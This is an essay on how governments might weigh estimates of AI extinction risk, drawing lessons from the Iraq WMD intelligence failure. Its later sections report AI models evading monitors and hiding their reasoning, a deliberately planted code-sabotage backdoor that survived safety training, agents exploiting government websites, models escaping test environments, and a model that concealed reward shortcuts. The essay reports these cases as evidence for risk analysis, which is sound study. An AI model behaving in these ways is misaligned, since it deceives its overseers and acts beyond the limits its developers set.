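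Even a government that put p(doom) at zero would have a reason to sabotage a rival's effort to build superintelligence, because a rival that kept control of it might be able to dictate to everyone else. A government that thinks extinction is possible has a further reason, since everyone may die if the rival loses control.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how large a danger would justify an attack. They write that a country can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that it poses an "unacceptable risk", which leaves the decision to whichever rival is most alarmed or most mistaken. Elsewhere they praise the physicist Arthur Compton, who said during the Manhattan Project that a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and they want people to be about that cautious with AI. They offer his figure as a limit on the risks that a country takes, not as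 a threshold for attacking someone else. If rivals did use it that way, they would attack over a probability thousands of times smaller than Cheney's one percent.

Yudkowsky had already proposed using force in a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for governments to shut down all large computer clusters that train AI, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as training became more efficient. Governments and armed forces would not be exempt. Countries would make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and would track every AI chip sold.

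Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He was not proposing a nuclear first strike, but a country that bombs a nuclear power's data center can't be sure how that power will respond.

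Both proposals resemble the invasion of Iraq in that they would let a government attack a country that has attacked nobody, because of what its technology might do later. They also depend on intelligence gathering. Satellites can find a large data center much more easily than a hidden laboratory, but satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or forecasting the weather.

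Yudkowsky's proposal also differs from the Iraq war in important ways. Bombing one building would kill far fewer people than occupying a country, if the conflict stopped there. His rule would bind the countries enforcing it, whereas the United States kept its own nuclear weapons while disarming Iraq. His argument, like MIRI's, starts from near-certain extinction rather than a small chance of it. If the chance of extinction were only one percent, an air strike would carry the same danger of war for about a hundredth of the expected benefit.

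### A ban that might start a war

Suppose that an international ban on advanced AI would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, but that enforcing it would add a one percent chance of a war that kills a billion people. The countervailing risk is then

0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million expected deaths

If the chance of extinction is one percent, the ban saves 0.01 × 0.1 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million lives on average, so it fails. If the chance is 10 percent, it saves 82 million and passes. The break-even chance is about 1.2 percent.

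| Chance of extinction | Average lives saved | Expected deaths from war | Ordinary test | If extinction counts as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 million | 10 million | reject | approve |
| 2% | 16.4 million | 10 million | approve | approve |
| 10% | 82 million | 10 million | approve | approve |

A government that treats a one percent chance of extinction as certain will expect the ban to save 820 million lives and approve it in every row. But the war also has a one percent chance of happening. If the government treats that as certain too, it will expect a billion deaths from the war and reject the ban in every row, including the one where the ban would save 72 million lives on balance. A government that has already made up its mind can therefore justify its decision by choosing which danger to treat as certain.

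At a one percent chance of extinction, the ordinary test is close, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If the ban removed an eighth of the risk instead of a tenth, it would save 10.25 million lives and barely pass. If a ten-year ban also delayed cures that would have saved a million people a year, the total loss would double to 20 million lives. The chance of extinction would then have to be about 2.4 percent to justify a ban that removed a tenth of the risk.

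Supporters can also change the ban. Stern and Wiener recommend measures that reduce several risks at once instead of trading one for another. If shared inspections made countries less suspicious of each other and cut the added chance of war to half a percent, the expected deaths from war would fall to 5 million. Leaving aside the delayed cures, the ban would then prevent more expected deaths than it caused, even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at only one percent.

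## Where do the probabilities come from, and what could correct them?

An international ban on advanced AI can fail the ordinary test if the chance of extinction is 1 percent and pass it if the chance is 2 percent, but nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. A wrong estimate does less harm if people can discover the mistake in time. The American and British governments were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, and hardly anything they learned in the last months before the invasion made them less sure.

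### Why the estimate of Iraq's weapons survived

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which presupposed that such programs existed. According to Stern and Wiener, a Senate committee later found that most of the assessment's key judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence.

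United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that year and found no such weapons, but this did not persuade the agencies. By then, the Bush administration was not alone in placing the burden of proof on Iraq. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under President Clinton, said everybody believed it belonged there. When her successor, Colin Powell, made the case for war at the United Nations in February 2003, Canada's foreign minister said the speech in effect shifted the burden from the United States to Saddam Hussein.

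A failed search should lower an estimate more when the search was more likely to succeed. Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that a country has banned weapons, and that inspectors would find them 70 percent of the time if it has them. In 100 such cases, inspectors would find weapons in 56 and nothing in 44, but 24 of those 44 countries would still have weapons. So after a failed search, the estimate should fall from 80 percent to about 55 percent. But if officials assume the country hides its weapons so well that inspectors would find them only 5 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the estimate only to about 79 percent.

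People who make the second assumption will learn almost nothing from inspections. The assumption wasn't absurd in Iraq's case, since Iraq had claimed in the 1990s to have several tons of the nerve agent VX. An internal CIA analysis argued that the prewar assessment had been reasonable given what analysts knew. But officials who expect inspectors to find nothing either way need other ways to check, and the agencies had very few. Since 1998 they had had no sources of their own in Iraq reporting on the weapons. They told the committee that keeping agents there was too difficult and dangerous. They relied on foreign governments and third parties, which might have had reasons to mislead them. They did not set up "red teams", groups whose job is to attack the prevailing view. When they learned of equipment that could help make such weapons but also had conventional uses, they ignored signs that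 Iraq was using some of it for conventional purposes.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from correcting the estimate. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could launch weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. The claim referred to weapons on a battlefield in Iraq, not a strike on Europe, but officials dropped that qualification while editing the drafts, and readers who couldn't see the intelligence had no way of knowing. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American analysts had started from old assumptions and supported them with secret information that was nearly worthless. The United States ended its search for the weapons in January 2005, after almost two years in control of the country.

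Analysts also had a selfish motive for bleak assessments. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, noticed it when he studied why Israeli intelligence had got Iraq wrong too. He traced it to 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in the Yom Kippur War and Israelis looked for people to punish. An analyst who will lose her career if she misses a threat, but nothing if she raises a false alarm, does best to follow Cheney's rule and report every threat, however unlikely.

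American analysts had just failed to foresee the September 11 attacks. The Senate committee found no evidence that politicians had pressed them to exaggerate Iraq's weapons programs, but if Brom is right, they had enough incentive to do so without pressure. Their mistake about Iraq did not reverse that incentive. When the presidential commission called the assessments "dead wrong", Bush emphasized that underestimating a threat could lead to tens of thousands of deaths.

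### Asking researchers about AI

People who estimate the chance of extinction by AI can't send inspectors to check, but they can ask the people who build the technology. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those it invited. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5 percent overall and 9 percent among researchers who had thought a lot about the question. Perhaps the danger seems greater after more thought, or perhaps people who are already worried think about it more.

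The answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcomes, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The questions went to different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the median would not have doubled because of the phrasing if researchers had a firm idea of the probability.

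AI Impacts had run a similar survey the year before. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance they gave an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. Either the researchers thought the earlier date made no difference to the danger, or their 5 percent estimate was not closely tied to their other beliefs.

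Nobody knows how the 85 percent who didn't reply would have answered. People who choose to work on the danger give much higher figures, as one would expect. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people invited to a summit of leaders in AI safety and related fields was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Other figures come from one person's judgment, like Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent in the next decade. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes such a number for an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the percentage sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also inadvertently shows how easily an estimate's time frame can change when it is repeated.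 A few lines after quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade", she restates his estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

A judgment without a number can also be informative, particularly when it changes. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He may have meant 2 percent or 30, so nobody could apply the ordinary test to his statement. But it shows that evidence had shifted the view of someone who started out more hopeful.

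### Multiplying the chances of failure

A person who can't answer a large question directly can try splitting it into smaller ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- People build it, but its goals keep it from destroying them (alignment).
- People build it and can reliably detect and disable any system that means to destroy them (oversight).

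Humanity needs only one of these to work. The three philosophers compare the situation to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head saves everyone. The chance of disaster is the chance of four tails:

p(doom) = (chance that science doesn't stop it) × (chance that a ban fails) × (chance that alignment fails) × (chance that oversight fails)

The probability for each route is the chance that it works if all the earlier routes have failed. If each probability is 50 percent, p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. The table gives the results for the five imaginary people Cappelen and colleagues describe.

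| Person | Science stops it | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each route is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and ends up with a chance of disaster 6,561 times smaller. So people can disagree enormously about p(doom) because of much smaller disagreements about each route. Someone who gave every route about a 68 percent chance of working would arrive at a p(doom) of one percent.

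Cappelen and colleagues think that p(doom) is at least 5 percent. They note that someone who is 80 percent sure that scientific obstacles or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must still be 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight will work to get p(doom) down to 5 percent. They see serious problems with all four. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into AI, a ban needs the whole world to agree, and powerful AI may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to keep working for thousands of years, while small chances of failure add up.

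That last problem depends on the period they chose, which is the next few thousand years. They also count near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as disasters. Someone who asked only about literal extinction in the next 20 years could accept all their reasoning and get a much lower number.

The multiplication also goes wrong if people forget that each probability should assume the earlier safeguards have failed. A moderate optimist may think that oversight generally has a 50 percent chance of working. But if alignment has failed because the AI deceived its makers, it may well deceive its overseers too. If that raises the chance that oversight fails to 90 percent, p(doom) rises from 6.25 percent to 11.25 percent.

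Forgetting a route to survival has the same effect. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than the four they list, and a fifth route with a 50 percent chance would halve every figure in the table. They say their approach puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. People who instead list the steps to disaster can err in the other direction, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one path and forgetting that other paths also lead to disaster.

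In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warns that averages mislead when the probability of each step towards catastrophe is very uncertain. Suppose that disaster requires two steps, and that the chance of each is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent. The average chance of each step is 50 percent, so the average chance of disaster is 25 percent. But in three of the four possible cases the chance of disaster is below 1 percent, and in the fourth it is 98 percent.

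A government that had to decide immediately should use the 25 percent figure, since it might be in the fourth case. But it would gain a great deal by first finding out which case it was in. Three times out of four it would learn that it could drop an expensive precaution, and otherwise it would learn that the precaution was urgent.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore all these figures. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes. A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilization, but they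 have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgment, which critics call feelings dressed up as numbers. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median expert forecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

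It might seem better to trust whoever has the best record on other questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record says little about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. She would rate a one in a million danger 10,000 times too high. Yet if the two predict different sets of events, it takes something like a hundred million predictions under a common scoring rule to show that she is worse. (If they predicted the same events, luck would affect both of them alike and roughly 100,000 predictions would do, which is still far more than anyone is likely to make.)

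The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible if it then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this pushes uncertain forecasters toward the high end of the range they have in mind, much as fear of blame pushed Brom's analysts. They also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

These are good reasons to distrust the difference between 1 percent and 3 percent, but weaker reasons to treat the chance as negligible, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that pessimists are right to put it at 10 percent. Her overall estimate should be about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the pessimists are right. The 1 percent is still unreliable,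 because the weight she gives them is also a guess. But to lower her estimate to one in a million, she would have to be almost certain that they are wrong, and the evidence is too poor to justify that.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave underestimation out of their essay. They think only people who want the state to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable principle about who has to justify their claims, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. They also predict that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one reader asked how they could know that if nobody can forecast such things.

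Huw Price would answer that decisions about AI can't wait for better estimates, just as the decision whether to launch *Challenger* couldn't. A government that leaves AI alone because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the chance of extinction were too low to justify any of the restrictions it rejects.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor government policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the danger from AI is negligible. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention.

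According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they didn't respond directly to Hubinger's 10 percent figure when it caused a panic in September 2026, but published an essay arguing that AI safety can't depend on alignment alone. They wanted governments and companies to confine and monitor AI systems in case alignment fails, use AI to defend against attacks by other AI, and prepare power and water systems to recover from attacks that succeed. They rejected both the fatalism of AI safety researchers and the dismissiveness of cybersecurity experts.

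Most of these measures would be worth taking at almost any p(doom), since human hackers attack power stations too. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore support them without trusting an estimate. This method doesn't work for a proposal that requires large sacrifices, such as a long halt. Such a policy may be foolish if the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent and essential if it is 20 percent, so refusing to estimate the chance doesn't help anyone decide.

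### What evidence could change an estimate?

A finding should raise someone's p(doom) if it is more likely in a world heading for disaster than in a safe one. If it is twice as likely in the first world, it doubles the odds of disaster. Someone who started at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, would move to 2 to 99, which is about 2 percent. Ten independent findings of that strength would move them from 1 percent to 91 percent, and ten equally strong findings in the other direction would bring them back to 1 percent. Real findings are seldom independent, but a poor first guess still matters less if people keep learning.

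Several findings published in 2026 should have changed careful people's estimates a little. In December the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that overseers rely on. Recent models also got better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. These findings are mainly evidence about oversight. If they led a moderate optimist to lower the chance that oversight works from 50 percent to 40 percent, p(doom) would rise from 6.25 percent to 7.5 percent.

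*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results from older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Good behavior had carried over to a situation the training didn't cover. If the same optimist therefore raised the chance that alignment works from 50 percent to 60, p(doom) would fall from 6.25 percent to 5. But one test of older models can't support a large change, and in December the head of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

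Researchers can check claims about dangerous AI much more thoroughly than anyone could check claims about Iraq's weapons. They can run an experiment thousands of times, change one thing, and publish the method so that a rival can repeat it. They can also build a dangerous system on purpose to find out whether their tests catch it, which weapons inspectors in Iraq could not do. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and the researchers knew it had failed because they had planted the behavior themselves.

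Companies also report accidents, though not always willingly. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its AI agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026, *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*). That July, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). These incidents make some kinds of loss of control more believable, since AI systems did act outside the limits their developers had set. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would require an AI to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

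Some of the evidence is nearly as hard for outsiders to check as the intelligence on Iraq. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. They are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. They also choose most of what they disclose, and OpenAI reportedly kept quiet about an incident that came before the July escape. Independent testers with access to unreleased models and a legal duty to report accidents would help.

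A more troubling similarity to Iraq is that tests may miss a danger that exists. If a dangerous model can recognize a test and behave well until it is over, a good result should barely lower anyone's estimate of the danger, just as a failed search barely changed the minds of people who thought Saddam could hide anything. But if someone treats bad behavior as proof of danger and good behavior as proof of deception, no test result can correct their estimate. The sensible response is to improve the tests, and researchers can measure how often a test misses real problems by planting flaws for it to find. The UK institute's findings are worrying partly because they suggest that reading a model's reasoning, one of the best tests, is getting worse.

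*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a case of this. A training run mistakenly penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

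Other sciences can help answer parts of the question. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that many accounts of how AI might kill everyone involve an engineered virus or nuclear weapons. Virologists can study whether any virus could do that, and how well vaccines and quarantines would work, without settling anything about AI. If they found that no virus could kill everyone, people whose p(doom) relied on that path should lower it. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view of the danger from misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, which security researchers can study as new models appear.

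None of this would directly test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Researchers can only study weaker systems and argue about how far the results extend, so honest people who read the same experiments may still give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

### Who gains from a high or low estimate?

Since nobody can check the final probability, people often judge it by the motives of whoever gives it. Benthall notes that the warnings of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Saying that a technology might end the world makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors.

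Safety researchers also have something to gain. Donors and governments give more money to work on a danger when they believe in it. Narayanan and Kapoor think claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Benthall, who supports regulating AI, admits that he perhaps benefits from the fear too.

But there is probably more money on the other side. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI and would lose an enormous amount of business if governments halted large training runs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a *New Yorker* reporter in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. AI companies need customers to trust their products, many of their employees own shares, and politicians want the growth and the military advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the least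 sensible people dominated the warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2025 and 2026 opportunities rather than risks were driving many political decisions. Skeptics also have reputations to protect, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*.

Blame also works differently inside a company than it did for the analysts Brom describes, who suffered for missing a threat but not for a false alarm. An engineer may be blamed at once for delaying a profitable product over a danger that turns out not to exist, but may not be blamed for years for letting a real one pass. NASA's managers let a real danger pass when they put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. An AI company that releases its models under pressure from competitors is more likely to underestimate a danger, as NASA's managers did, than to overestimate it, as the analysts did with Iraq.

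Motives affect how much a statement should change anyone's mind, but they don't show whether it is true. If a company would warn about extinction whether or not it believed in the danger, its warning is no evidence either way. The same is true of reassurance from a chip maker. A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence, and an experiment that a competitor can repeat is stronger still. Google had little to gain by admitting that its mistake had taught a model to hide its shortcuts, and any other company can train a model the same way to see if it happens again.
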